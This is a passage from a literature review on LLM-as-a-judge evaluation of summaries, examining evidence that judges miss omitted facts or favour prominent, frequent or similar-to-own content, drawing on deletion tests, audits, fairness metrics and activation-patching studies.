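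*AbsenceBench* (2025) tests the same ability outside summarisation. Models compare an original document with an edited one and have to identify the missing text. Fox and colleagues report that models scored between 86.2% and 99.5% on F1 when looking for inserted text. F1 combines how much of the text they found with how much of their answer was correct. On removed text, scores fell by an average of 56.9%. Marking the gaps with placeholders recovered much of the loss, which suggests that models struggle when there is no text to point to.

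It is unclear which of these results applies when a judge compares two summaries directly. With X and Y both in the prompt, the inspectors' warning missing from X appears as an extra clause in Y, and models are good at spotting extra text. The judges in the clinical and meeting tests saw one summary at a time, so they had no second summary to compare it with. A deletion test with both versions in the prompt would better match how developers use direct ranking.

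### Judges that prefer more informative summaries

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from a study in which judges saw all the candidates at once. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human-written summaries with those of five models from 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5. The same five models acted as judges. They worked through 11,499 sources from five datasets:

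- Chinese web novels (CNNSum);
- research papers rewritten for the public (SciNews);
- sets of news articles about the same event (DiverseSumm);
- recorded conference talks (VISTA);
- European Union legislation in 24 languages (EurLexSum).

Each judge read the source and six unlabelled summaries in random order. It scored every summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. The prompt defined informativeness as capturing the key information in the source, which is close to completeness.

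Models may favour their own writing, so Liu and colleagues excluded each judge's scores and rankings of its own summaries and averaged those of the other four judges. The human summaries then beat each model's in 70% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. Crowd workers ranking a subset of the same material preferred the human summaries in 66% to 90% of comparisons. The table shows the judges' average score for the human summaries minus their average score for each model's. The figures in brackets include the model's scores for its own summaries.

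| Human lead over | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Qwen3.5-397B | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | +0.24 (+0.21) | +0.38 (+0.30) | +0.42 (+0.34) | +0.31 (+0.28) | +0.47 (+0.37) |
| Faithfulness | +0.34 (+0.23) | +0.49 (+0.26) | +0.41 (+0.30) | +0.53 (+0.33) | +0.38 (+0.32) |
| Coherence | +0.02 (−0.13) | −0.12 (−0.16) | +0.06 (−0.02) | +0.15 (+0.09) | −0.03 (−0.10) |
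| Conciseness | +0.09 (−0.01) | −0.04 (−0.09) | −0.18 (−0.24) | +0.17 (+0.06) | +0.10 (+0.05) |

The judges rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful than every model's, but the models scored higher in some comparisons of coherence and conciseness. Including judges' ratings of their own summaries narrowed the human lead on informativeness but never reversed it, though it did reverse three of the narrow leads on coherence and conciseness.

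Length cannot explain the preference, since the human summaries were shorter relative to their sources. When two summaries differed, each judge agreed with the majority of annotators about which was more informative in 79% to 84% of cases, a higher rate than on any of the other three dimensions. On SciNews, the human summaries' lead in informativeness grew from 0.18 points for the shortest third of the papers to 0.54 for the longest, as one would expect if models leave out more of a long text and judges notice.

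This evidence is against a general preference for incomplete summaries. It conflicts less with the deletion tests, because those removed a single fact from an otherwise identical text, while the human and model summaries may have differed in many facts. The judges in this study also saw six candidates in one prompt, which showed them what each summary could have included. They were recent models and were given detailed definitions of each score.

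The informativeness scores may partly reflect writing style. Human summaries used more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences, so a judge could have recognised their style and raised all their scores. If so, human summaries should have led by more on coherence and conciseness than they did, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out.

### Whether completeness counts in the overall ranking

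A judge can rate completeness accurately when asked about it and still give it little weight when choosing the best summary. The overall win rates don't show whether these judges gave it weight. The human summaries ranked above even models that wrote more coherently, which could be because they were more complete. But they were also more faithful, and that alone could explain the rankings.

If a judge ignored informativeness and ranked summaries by the sum of the other three scores, the averages in the table show that the human summaries would still lead on average, by between 0.29 points (against Gemini) and 0.85 points (against Qwen). The win rates therefore don't show whether a judge values completeness. To find out, researchers would need pairs in which the more complete summary is no more faithful than the other, such as X and Y.

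The prompt may also have increased the weight of completeness. It required a score on every dimension before the overall ranking, so each judge had already scored how informative the summaries were. Developers who use direct ranking often skip this step, as Lee and colleagues did. Liu and colleagues warn that a single overall judgement can confuse fluency with the amount of information, although they are writing about human annotators.

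### Relevance ratings by smaller judges

Developers who run their own judges often use smaller models than these. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. The models rated the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, a standard collection based on 100 news articles, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of eight people. One of the four rating dimensions, relevance, measures how well a summary selects the important content. This overlaps with completeness, but a summary can also lose marks for including unimportant details.

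Cong and colleagues wanted to know which summaries are hard to judge, as distinct from which are bad. They used a statistical model in which the odds of a higher rating depend on the summary's quality $\theta_i$, the rater's severity $\rho_r$, the strictness of the dimension $\delta_d$ and the step between neighbouring points on the scale $\tau_c$:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{rating} = c+1)}{P(\text{rating} = c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

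They fitted this separately to the human and LLM ratings and measured how far the actual ratings fell from the predicted ones. A summary counted as hard on a given dimension if its average distance was above the group's overall median.

Relevance was about equally hard for both groups, with 43.0% of summaries hard for people and 41.6% for the models. On consistency, SummEval's term for faithfulness, the figures were 50.8% and 74.7%. This need not contradict the clinical test, where judges handled faithfulness far better than completeness, because the two studies measure different things. A summary counts as hard when its ratings scatter, and judges could all agree on a relevance score while overlooking the same missing fact.

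Although the totals for relevance were similar, people and models mostly found different summaries hard. Of the 1,600 summaries, 356 (22%) were easy for people but hard for the models, compared with about 24% expected if the two groups' difficulties were unrelated. These tended to be short summaries that compressed the article heavily, the kind likely to omit the most. This is only an association, and it doesn't show that the judges scored those summaries too high. For training, it means that a small judge's relevance ratings may be least dependable where omissions are most common.

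### Short summaries in an early test of GPT-4

In an older study, GPT-4 appears to have favoured shorter summaries even when judging completeness. Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, collected 245 news stories, each covered by ten articles, and asked how many of the differing answers and viewpoints a summary included. To test for a bias toward length, they lengthened each summary by duplicating its text, then asked GPT-4 to score completeness from 1 to 5.

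Both versions contain the same facts, so they should get the same completeness score. When GPT-4 graded one summary at a time, it scored the original higher in 53.5% of cases and the duplicated version higher in 16.3%. Huang and colleagues describe this as a preference for shorter summaries. However, the longer version added only repetition, which many readers would also dislike, and the test never compared a short summary with a longer one that had more facts. The test shows that a fault of style affected GPT-4's completeness scores, but not that GPT-4 prefers summaries that omit facts.

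The bias almost disappeared when GPT-4 saw both versions together. It preferred the original in 1.1% of cases and the duplicated version in 0.8%. This supports the idea that judges can assess content more easily when they compare texts directly. But when GPT-4 compared the completeness of summaries by different models, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 60% of the time, and its inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured whichever summary came second. Even after Huang and colleagues combined both orders, its direct comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.32 with human judgements, slightly lower than the 0.37 for its single scores.

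## Audits of what language models select when they rank or summarise

Deletion tests show whether a judge notices a missing fact, but they reveal little about what kind of content a model prefers when it has many items to choose from. To study this, researchers have asked models to pick posts for a social media feed and checked which parts of a source the models keep in their summaries. But most of these audits test models as curators or summarisers, and a model may behave differently when it judges summaries.

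### Ten posts out of a hundred

In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash choose posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit. In each trial, a model read 100 randomly drawn posts, without author names or like counts, and returned the ten it ranked highest. The prompt had six versions that differed only in their opening sentence. The neutral version told the model to rank the posts, with no further criterion. The other five asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, attract likes and comments, inform people, or start a debate.

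The researchers tested three models on three platforms with six prompts, and ran 100 trials of each of the 54 combinations. The models produced 5,400 rankings and chose 54,000 posts from the 540,000 they were shown. The abstract incorrectly gives 540,000 as the number of selections.

All three models favoured polarised posts. On a polarisation scale from 0 to 1, the chosen posts averaged 0.208 higher than the pool under the neutral prompt and 0.149 higher under the informative prompt, which gave the models no reason to select divisive material. The difference averaged only about 0.02 under the prompts about general interest and going viral.

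Tone depended more on the prompt. Under the engagement prompt, which asked for likes and comments, Claude's choices were 0.153 points more negative than the pool on a scale from −1 to 1, Gemini's 0.134 and GPT-4o Mini's 0.027. Under the informative prompt, the models' choices averaged 0.027 points more positive than the pool. All three models also favoured toxic language under the engagement prompt and avoided it under the informative one.

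The engagement results are weak evidence of what the models themselves favour, because the engagement prompt required them to predict other people's behaviour, and an angry post may well collect more likes. The neutral prompt is closer to direct ranking, but its criterion is vague. Every version of the prompt ended with an instruction to order the posts from most to least relevant, without specifying relevant to what.

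Polarisation explained 5.5% of the variance on average, more than any of the other twelve features the researchers measured. To get this figure, they took Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, and converted it with

$$R^2 = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + 4}.$$

A value of 5.5% corresponds to a gap of almost half a standard deviation. But the formula assumes two groups of equal size, and the models chose only one post in ten. In a later audit, the same researchers replaced the 4 in the formula with $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of posts chosen. With $p = 0.1$, the same gap explains only about 2% of the variance.

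### Polarised posts or news posts

The polarisation score may largely measure whether a post is about news. A classifier trained on tweets supplied both the polarisation scores and the topic labels, and the two are nearly interchangeable in the published averages. On Twitter/X the average polarisation score was 0.45, and 44.6% of posts had the label "news and social concern". The figures were 0.80 and 77.5% on Bluesky, and 0.82 and 82.3% on Reddit. The models' choices shifted both measures by similar amounts:

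| Prompt | Rise in polarisation score | Rise in share of news and social concern |
|---|---|---|
| Start a debate | 0.231 | 0.246 |
| Neutral | 0.208 | 0.221 |
| Attract likes and comments | 0.157 | 0.173 |
| Inform people | 0.149 | 0.129 |

The last column averages the published figures for the three platforms. Pagan and colleagues treat the two measures as separate features. If both capture the same thing, the models were mainly choosing posts about public affairs over posts about sport and daily life, which is an understandable response to a request for relevant posts.

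For their second audit, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 Twitter/X posts by 1,000 survey respondents. They kept the six prompts from the first audit and replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the models saw only the text of the posts and were given the neutral prompt, the share of posts about news and social concern was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts they chose than among those they did not.

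The models also favoured longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. Depending on the prompt, the chosen posts were 14 to 40 characters longer, a large difference given that the average post had 92 characters. Topic explained 4.4% of the variance, length 2.9% and sentiment 1.4%.

News posts may be longer and more negative than others, so the researchers fitted a model with all the features together, comparing each chosen post only with others from the same set of 100. Negative and opinionated language still made a post more likely to be selected, so the preference for negativity is less likely to be a side effect of topic or length.

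The sentiment results don't establish a preference for sensational wording. The tool that measured sentiment applies rules to the words of a post, so a plain report that a fire killed three people can score as negative. The audits therefore cannot separate a preference for grim events from a preference for dramatic descriptions of them, whereas the headline experiments held the event fixed.

The second audit also tested likes and retweets, a direct sign of prominence. When the prompt showed these counts for each post, the average number of likes on the chosen posts rose from 2.8 to 7.8. A few very popular posts can move this average, since more than half of the posts in the pool had no likes, but the models clearly used the counts. Prompts for ranking summaries seldom contain comparable information.

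### From posts to summaries

Ranking different posts by interest is a different task from ranking summaries of one source by quality. Candidate summaries of the factory-fire article all concern the same fire, so a general preference for news gives a judge no reason to put X above W. The preference might matter if the article also covered a political dispute over factory inspections. A judge might then favour the summary that gave the dispute more space, though neither audit tested this.

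The audits also can't measure completeness. A post, unlike a summary, has no source whose key facts it could omit, and in the first audit the models saw only the first 200 characters of longer posts. The preference for length is the result most likely to carry over to summaries, because GPT-4 has preferred longer summaries when comparing them. That preference could even work against the claim, since a longer summary has room for more facts.

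The dependence on the prompt probably carries over too, as the headline ratings suggested. The audits don't show whether people would choose differently, because no humans ranked the same sets of posts.

### Topics that are rare in a genre

Testing for a bias toward frequent content requires a different method. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examines what models keep as their summaries get shorter, on the assumption that they drop the least important information first.

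The researchers had 13 models, released up to 2024, summarise clinical trial abstracts, related-work sections of computational linguistics papers, discussion sections of astrophysics papers, and meeting transcripts. The models wrote summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. GPT-4o then helped draw up questions that summaries in each genre typically answer, such as which condition a trial treated.

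For every document and question, another model wrote a reference answer from the document and split it into separate claims, $A_t$. The score for a summary $s$ is the share of those claims that it supports:

$$f(t,s) = \frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{a \in A_t} e(a,s)$$

Here $t$ is the question, and $e(a,s)$ is 1 if summary $s$ supports claim $a$ and 0 otherwise. A question counts as salient if even short summaries answer it. The researchers averaged the score only over documents that contain an answer, so a topic doesn't score low just because few documents mention it.

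Summaries of the clinical trial abstracts included the study's purpose and the condition treated even at 10 words. Study design and statistical significance mostly appeared only once summaries reached 100 words. How often a topic appeared across the abstracts did not by itself predict whether the models kept it. Only 40% of the abstracts discussed biological markers and 26% discussed adverse effects, but the summaries regularly included these topics when the abstract covered them.

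This counts against the idea that models keep a fact because such facts are common in the genre, though the test covers a limited range. The researchers prompted for questions that could be answered from most documents in the genre, and on average a document contained answers to between 84% and 97% of its genre's questions. A fact as unusual as the inspectors' warning would probably never have become a question. The two rare topics the researchers cite are also important, since doctors have good reason to care about adverse effects.

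The researchers also asked some of the models to rate the importance of each question directly, which is closer to what a judge does. The ratings matched the models' own summaries poorly, with an average correlation of 0.33 and a range from 0.12 for OLMo, a small open model, to 0.56 for GPT-4o Mini. For example, three physicians all rated a trial's main statistical results 5 on a five-point scale, and the models' ratings came to 4.0, but the place of those results in the models' summaries corresponded to only 2.5.

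A model may therefore leave a fact out of its own summary and still call it important when asked. This makes what models omit when summarising weaker evidence of what they overlook when judging. But when the researchers repeated the request with the questions in a different order, a model's ratings had an average correlation of only 0.45 with its earlier ones. The correlation with experts' ratings was also weak, at 0.32 on average and 0.53 for GPT-4o. The experts often disagreed with each other, with correlations ranging from 0.16 for astrophysics to 0.60 for meetings.

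### Minority views among many sources

Studies of opinion summaries examine frequency across sources. The prompt contains many reviews, posts or survey answers, which gives the model evidence of which view is most common. In the genre study, a model summarised one document at a time, so its only information about what was common came from its training.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), the largest of these studies, compared 18 LLMs as summarisers of public consultations. 3,000 people in the United States wrote answers to ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, and the LLMs' summaries systematically under-represented minority positions.

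The evidence of under-representation comes from DeliberationJudge, a small model trained on 3,600 human evaluations. It reads one person's opinion beside a summary and predicts how that person would rate the summary. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with individual human ratings. When it ranked five summarisers by how well they represented opinions, the rank correlation with the human order was 0.60, which can easily occur by chance with only five items. The model's imperfect accuracy therefore limits how reliable the evidence is.

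General-purpose LLM judges did worse on the same task. Their correlation with human ratings did not exceed 0.4 on any dimension, and the best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged about 0.20. Some of the disagreement may reflect personal taste, because each evaluation came from a single annotator. A low correlation also doesn't show the direction of the errors. To find out whether LLM judges favour summaries of the majority view, researchers would need to compare the judges' errors for people in the majority and people in the minority.

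Older results are less uniform. *Examining Bias in Opinion Summarisation Through the Perspective of Opinion Diversity* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that BART and ChatGPT captured diverse opinions on three COVID-19 topics better than the other systems tested. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) reports low fairness both in the summaries of nine LLMs on six datasets and in the human-written reference summaries, so people also under-represent some groups when they summarise.

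Any such finding depends on what counts as fair. One standard, proportional representation, gives each group the same share of the summary as it has of the sources. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, object that sources repeat one another. If two thirds of a hotel's reviews are positive and mostly make the same two points, a proportional summary has to repeat itself. Their alternative, Equal Coverage, requires that a summary sentence be equally likely to match a document from any group:

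$$EC = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\,p(d,s) - p(d,s \mid a=k)\,\big|$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups, $p(d,s)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen document supports a randomly chosen summary sentence, and $p(d,s \mid a=k)$ is the same probability for documents in group $k$. A score of zero means that this probability is the same for every group.

Suppose eight newspapers report only the gas leak and two report only the inspectors' warning. If a summary has one sentence on each fact, half of its sentences match each newspaper, so it scores 0. A summary that mentions only the leak fully matches the eight newspapers and does not match the other two. The overall probability of a match is 0.8, and the score is $\frac{1}{2}(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5$. Under proportional representation, the leak should take up about four fifths of the summary. Proportional representation therefore requires a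 preference for frequent content, which can be a fault under the first standard. Leaving the warning out entirely fails both standards.

Li and colleagues tested 13 models from 2023 and 2024 with their measure of how unevenly a summary covers different groups of documents. Higher scores mean less even coverage. On news articles labelled by their stance on a claim, the models' summaries scored between 0.112 and 0.142, compared with 0.018 for randomly extracted sentences. The gap was small on product reviews, where the models scored 0.068 to 0.088 and random sentences scored 0.062. The comparison probably makes random sentences look better than they are, because a copied sentence often matches only the document it came from. This keeps coverage low for every group, so it can't differ much between groups.

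Almost all the models over-represented some groups, though not necessarily the largest ones. The researchers balanced the inputs so that each viewpoint dominated equally often. A model that over-represents negative reviews under these conditions is favouring that viewpoint, and may do so even when it is rare, so the bias need not come from frequency.

These findings are compatible with those of the genre study. A model can keep a topic that is rare in clinical trials when an abstract stresses it, and still drop an opinion that only a few of 300 people share. The genre result is more relevant to a judge comparing summaries of a single article, while the opinion studies apply when the source is a collection, such as ten newspaper reports. None of these studies isolates the effect of repeating a fact within one article or across the candidate summaries.

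*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) warns that summaries built from answers to set questions may still favour the dominant view over minority ones, because the answers can reflect it too. Proposed remedies include *REFER* (2025), which gives the model the frequency of each opinion, and FairPO, which trains on preference pairs designed for fairness (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, 2025).

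### Changes in tone and attention to the opening

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that models changed the sentiment of the source in 26.42% of summaries and over-weighted its beginning in 10.12%, averaged over all the models tested. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* lists six tested models, mostly small ones: Phi-3 Mini, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Current frontier models may behave differently.

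An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* by Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), explains the measurements. The researchers used 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. GPT-4o Mini classified each source and its summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers counted any difference between the two as a change of framing.

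A change can therefore make a summary calmer as well as more dramatic. The four models in the earlier version turned a neutral source negative in 7.3% to 8.6% of interview summaries, and a negative source neutral in 8.9% to 13.1%. In product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. These models toned their sources down at least as often as they heightened them, so the headline figure of 26.42% does not measure how often models sensationalise.

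To measure attention to the opening, the researchers divided each source into three equal parts and calculated each part's similarity to the summary. They counted a summary as biased if its similarity to the first part exceeded its similarity to the middle by more than 0.05. This measure doesn't count summaries that lean just as far toward the middle, so some of the 10.12% may be ordinary variation. Favouring the start can also be sensible, because many texts introduce their main point there, as news reports usually do with their most important facts.

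A summary's tone can affect readers' decisions. UC San Diego describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or LLM summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. The researchers had picked examples with extreme changes of framing, so the difference isn't typical of LLM summaries.

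The framing result matters for training mainly because it concerns the summaries that a judge has to rank. If each summary independently had a 26.42% chance of changing the tone, about 39% of pairs would contain exactly one summary with a changed tone. The true share is probably lower, because some sources are more likely than others to cause a change in every summary. Still, a judge sensitive to tone would often be comparing summaries that differ in tone, even when no developer had tried to produce a sensational one.

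## Why a judge might favour prominent content

The tests and audits measure what models choose but seldom explain why. At least five things could lead a judge to rank X, the factory-fire summary without the inspectors' warning, above Y or W. They could all operate at once, and each accounts for a different part of the claim.

### An omission leaves no text to examine

A judge can check a wrong fact in the summary against the source, but an omission leaves nothing in the summary to check. This could explain why judges in the deletion tests caught added or altered content far more often than omissions.

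*AbsenceBench* attributes the difficulty of detecting missing text to attention, the part of an LLM that relates each token to others in the text, because a removed passage leaves no tokens to attend to. Marking the gaps improved performance by 41.9% on average with the better of two markers, but a marker also reveals where the gaps are, which would make the task easier under almost any explanation.

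Fox and colleagues used the same idea to predict that rewording the question would help little and that giving the judge something concrete to look for would help more. Their clinical tests supported both predictions. About a third of the improvement came from listing the facts to check, and the rest from asking for a separate verdict on each. But breaking a task into steps can also help models for other reasons.

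In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) studied the internal workings of two open judges from 2024: Themis, built on Llama 3 8B, and Prometheus, built on Mistral 7B. Both have 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position separately. They used GPT-4o to insert single errors into news summaries, then had each judge rate the clean and corrupted versions from 1 to 5.

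The main method was activation patching. The researchers ran the judge on the clean summary and saved its internal values, called activations. They then ran it on the corrupted summary, replaced the values at one layer and position with the saved ones, and measured how far the output returned to normal:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

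Here $X$ is a measure of the judge's output, such as the expected rating. If the clean summary has an expected rating of 4.2 and the corrupted one 3.2, a patch that brings the rating to 3.7 has an effect of 0.5.

The results suggest a sequence of steps. MLPs in layers 0 to 5 register the altered word at its own position. Attention compares the word with other text and, around layers 13 to 15, carries the result to the last position in the prompt, where the judge will write its rating. In Prometheus, some of this attention occurs in later layers. The MLPs in the upper layers then turn the result into a score.

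To find out when the score forms, Vasava and Jiang decoded the values at each layer as if that layer were the last. In Themis, the five possible ratings had almost no probability until about layer 22. Their probability rose most sharply at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus, and at the same layers on a second news dataset. Llama 3 8B, without Themis's training as a judge, used a similar route and formed its rating at layer 28. General-purpose models that developers prompt to act as judges may therefore work similarly, although the evidence covers only small models.

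All eight error types alter existing text, and none deletes a fact. Four affect the language (prepositions, tenses, spelling and word order), and four affect the facts (names, numbers or dates, pronoun references and reversed meanings). Vasava and Jiang needed errors they could tie to particular tokens, and a deleted fact leaves no tokens. Their findings fit the idea that judges need text to examine but don't test it. The researchers also excluded changes of style, so the study doesn't cover sensational wording either.

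Part of the study's analysis covers only errors that changed the expected rating by at least 0.05 points. This happened in 50% to 70% of pairs with factual errors and 25% to 40% of pairs with language errors. The judges barely reacted to the other errors, even though those errors had a position in the text. The lack of a position therefore can't be the only reason that judges overlook flaws.

The order of the prompt may add to the difficulty. In models like Llama, each token can draw only on the text before it, and the Themis prompt puts the article before the summary. When the model processes the article's sentence about the inspectors, it cannot yet detect that the warning is missing from the summary, so it has to make that comparison later. This constraint follows from how such models work, but Vasava and Jiang did not test its effect.

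If judges overlooked a missing fact just as often when another summary in the prompt stated it, that would be evidence against this explanation. Even if the explanation is correct, it only covers why judges tolerate omissions. It doesn't explain why a judge would prefer X to W, because each of those summaries lacks a fact that the other states.

Surface cues may also influence scores directly. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) argues that judge bias is an internal mapping from surface cues to scores, which researchers can locate in the model's activations and manipulate. Vasava and Jiang concluded that their judges follow a structured procedure instead of relying on such a mapping. Both accounts could be right, since a judge may compare facts when it detects an error and still respond to surface cues when there is none. Such a mapping would more naturally explain a preference for summary Z's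 dramatic wording.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a similar division in Gemma 3 12B (2025), where components in early layers encode the input and those in late layers evaluate it. In one example, adjusting a single attention head along one direction changed a rating from 3 to 4. The model was rating how similar two sentences were, so the example gives no direct evidence about omissions.

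### Prompts that ask for the main points

A judge's instructions may also lead it to treat the inspectors' warning as optional. In *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained small models on the models' own verdicts about pairs of summaries. The judge prompt describes a good summary as a shorter text that has the "essence" of the original and conveys its "key information". It then defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and the judge has to pick the better summary.

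The definition of coverage allows some omissions. A summary has good coverage if it mentions the main information needed to understand the situation, and poor coverage if a reader would miss several important pieces of information. X omits only one key fact, the warning, and readers can still understand that a gas leak caused a deadly fire. A judge that gave X full marks for coverage would arguably be following the prompt.

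Other prompts set a different standard. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 almost the same opening definition but asked for a summary that conveys "the same information" as the original post. Vasava and Jiang prompted Prometheus to rate how accurately and completely a summary captured the article's main facts, and included rated examples. One summary of an interest-rate cut received 4 out of 5, although it left out that this was the third cut of the year and that trade tensions had contributed. A summary of an earthquake received 3 after omitting the magnitude and the tsunami advisories. A judge following these examples would deduct only a few points for missing details.

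Two earlier results suggest that prompt wording has a limited effect. In the clinical tests, an instruction to report omissions helped one judge only slightly. In the 2026 comparison of human and model summaries by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, the prompt also referred to key information, yet the judges rated the human summaries as more informative. A judge asked about key information can therefore still reward completeness, but it has to decide which facts are key.

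None of these studies changes the definition while keeping the summaries fixed. A simple experiment would be to ask a judge whether X or Y better captures the essence of the article, and separately which better covers every key fact. If X won equally often under both prompts, the wording would not be the cause.

### A preference for text like the judge's own

If LLMs, including the judge, tend to put the same facts in their summaries, a judge that favours text like its own may also favour those facts. It could therefore prefer content that is frequent across the candidates even when it sees only two of them and doesn't know how many others mention, for example, the gas leak.

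Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Blind to the Human Touch*. Nine models from 2024 and 2025, mostly with between 1 and 12 billion parameters, made over 94,000 judgments comparing human-written summaries with LLM summaries of the same articles. The articles were news from CNN/DailyMail and how-to guides from WikiSum. The researchers kept only articles whose human summary had 95 to 105 words, so that a preference for length would have little influence.

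Fang and colleagues gave the judge the article and both summaries and asked it to choose the best one, without defining "best". They showed each pair in both orders and counted a verdict only if the judge chose the same summary both times, treating the remaining pairs as ties. To measure how much wording the two summaries shared, they averaged four standard scores for overlapping words and phrases.

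The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap. For all but the smallest judge, Gemma 3 1B, the preference for LLM summaries grew as the overlap fell. When the overlap score exceeded 0.5, Mistral 7B chose the LLM summary in less than a quarter of cases. Larger judges also favoured summaries by Gemma 3 1B, so the preference was not limited to the judge's own writing or to strong writers.

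This pattern doesn't show why the judges preferred the LLM summaries. When two texts are nearly identical, position bias determines more of the verdicts, so any consistent preference would become easier to see as the texts diverged. The texts with the highest overlap scores were also made differently. To fill that part of the range, Fang and colleagues had models rephrase the human summaries while keeping many of their long phrases, which would usually preserve their facts as well.

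The judges may have been right to prefer the LLM summaries. Hu and colleagues noted that, by 2023, research suggested LLMs had reached human level on CNN/DailyMail. The human summaries in that dataset are bullet points, so a judge might prefer an LLM's connected prose. Fang and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same pairs.

The newer and more capable judges tested by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues mostly preferred the human summaries, which shows that not every LLM judge generally prefers machine-written text. That study also used detailed criteria and different datasets, so the size and date of the models may not explain the whole difference.

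Shared words are only indirect evidence of shared facts. The paraphrase "Three people died when leaking gas set a plant alight" states the same key facts as X but shares only four words with it ("three", "people", "gas" and "a"). W shares six words with X, although it replaces the gas leak with the inspectors' warning. A word-overlap score would therefore rate W as more similar to X than the paraphrase is.

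*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* offers some support for this step, as its results suggest that LLMs share some habits of selection. It measured how much models agreed on which claims to include in their summaries, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Repeated summaries by the same model scored about 0.80 for clinical trials and 0.75 for the other genres. Models from the same family did not consistently agree more than models from different families, and newer and larger models tended to agree more with GPT-4o Mini.

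It is less clear that LLMs apply those habits when judging, because the models' ratings of importance matched their own summaries poorly. To separate facts from style, researchers could have one model rewrite all the candidate summaries in the same style, then test whether judges still favour the facts that LLMs usually select. If the judges no longer did, similar wording would be the better explanation.

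### Neglected parts of long sources

A judge can penalise a summary for omitting a fact only if it registered that fact in the source. This is harder when the source is long, and prominent facts have an advantage because writers often put them near the beginning or repeat them. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge has a 60% chance of registering any one mention of a fact. It then has a 60% chance of registering a warning that appears once. For a gas leak that appears four times, the chance is $1 - 0.4^4$, or about 97%, if the chances for each mention are independent. A judge could therefore favour facts that the source repeats without having any explicit preference for them.

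*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in both summarisers and judges. Six models from 2023 and 2024 summarised sources from each of five datasets, and the researchers had divided each source into five or ten parts. For a sixth dataset, with sources of almost 88,000 words, they used existing summaries by GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A smaller checking model, MiniCheck, then tested each summary sentence against each part of the source.

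Summary sentences about the middle of the source were often less faithful than those about the beginning or end. On the shortest sources, however, the models mainly favoured the beginning, and on the longest dataset Gemini was more faithful to the middle than to either end. As the researchers added documents, summaries at first became less faithful, but on several datasets they later improved as the models focused more on the end.

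A summary can be faithful without being complete, for example if it describes the middle of an article accurately but leaves out most of it. To separate the two, Wan and colleagues matched each summary sentence to the part of the source that best supported it. They also examined how much the summaries drew on each part, and again found either a U shape or a preference for the beginning. That result is closer to the claim about omissions, though it concerns models writing summaries rather than judging them.

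The test of judges is more directly relevant. GPT-4o decided whether summaries were faithful, and the researchers compared its verdicts with human labels. They then reordered the source, placing the documents most similar to the summary at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. The table shows GPT-4o's balanced accuracy, which gives faithful and unfaithful summaries equal weight, so guessing would score 50%.

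| Dataset | Original order | Most similar first | Most similar in the middle | Most similar last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 57.6% | 56.6% | 55.1% | 57.0% |
| Chemistry papers | 63.4% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 59.7% |
| Medical papers | 80.1% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| News (MultiNews) | 52.2% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| News (DiverseSumm) | 57.4% | 55.0% | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| Average | 62.1% | 63.3% | 61.7% | 63.1% |

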